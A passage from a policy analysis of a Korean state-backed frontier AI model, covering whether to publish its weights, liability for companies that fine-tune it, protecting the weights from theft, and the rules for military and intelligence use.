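The danger of publishing the model depends on what attackers can already download. If the Korean model is six months behind the best Chinese open-weight model, publishing it gives most attackers little they don't already have. The exception is anything it does unusually well, such as writing convincing Korean phishing messages or finding flaws in software used mainly in Korea, both of which would be valuable to North Korean hackers.

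If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, the Korean model, if published, might become the strongest anyone could download. Korea would then have the most reason to own a frontier model, but publishing it would also be most dangerous. The ministry should therefore not promise open weights in the tender. It could instead allow publication only if an already public model performs at least as well on an independent test of finding and exploiting software flaws.

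Until then, the developer could give vetted defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and publish a smaller model without the security training. The smaller model would meet much of the demand from hospitals, companies and universities. Someone could restore part of the missing security ability with further training, so the smaller model should pass the same test before release.

According to BSA, if a company's changes to a published model bring it within Article 32, the draft notice would give that company all the duties, including those for training it had no part in. If the developer published a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another company added 10²⁵, the second company would have to assess risks from data it had never seen, while the original developer might have no duties. BSA's proposal to limit the second company's duties to its own changes is fair, but the original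 developer should then be responsible for the rest.

### Guarding a closed model

Keeping the weights private helps only if nobody steals them. An intruder could copy a trillion-parameter model, about one terabyte of data, over a 10-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes. If the cluster's outgoing traffic were capped at 100 megabits per second, the copy would take about 22 hours, which would give the security team time to notice.

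Some features of the project make the model easier to steal. Researchers may come on loan from several rivals, and a cloud company may host the chips. Banks and government agencies may also want copies on their own machines, which would give thieves more targets.

The draft notice defines an incident as a risk that materializes, or serious harm to public safety, because of a malfunction or similar problem. The theft of weights might not count as an incident until someone used them to cause harm. California's law covers the theft of weights only if it leads to death, injury or damage to property. The investment contract should require the developer to report any theft immediately, because defenders can prepare only if they know an attacker has the model.

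### Military and intelligence use

In October the ministry said the frontier project would address national security needs, Nam reported. The ministry did not say whether this meant protecting civilian networks or supplying the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The government's AI action plan for 2026–2028, which predates the project, lists AI-based defense as one of its 12 strategic fields, and SK Telecom has already supplied a model from the contest for defense use. Some military use is therefore likely unless the contract forbids it.

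Supporters can argue that Korea should not depend on foreign models for defense, where losing access would do the most harm. But a model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for an intelligence agency, which may prefer to keep a flaw secret and exploit it, leaving everyone who uses the software exposed. Foreign customers may also hesitate to trust a company that works closely with Korean intelligence, just as Korea worries about hidden behavior in Chinese models.

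The AI Basic Act exempts AI used only for defense or national security, in categories set by decree. A general model with civilian users would not qualify, but a separate military version might, and Article 32 would then not apply to it. The ministry could close this gap by requiring the same safety tests for every version in the investment contract, with a team with security clearance reviewing results that cannot be published.
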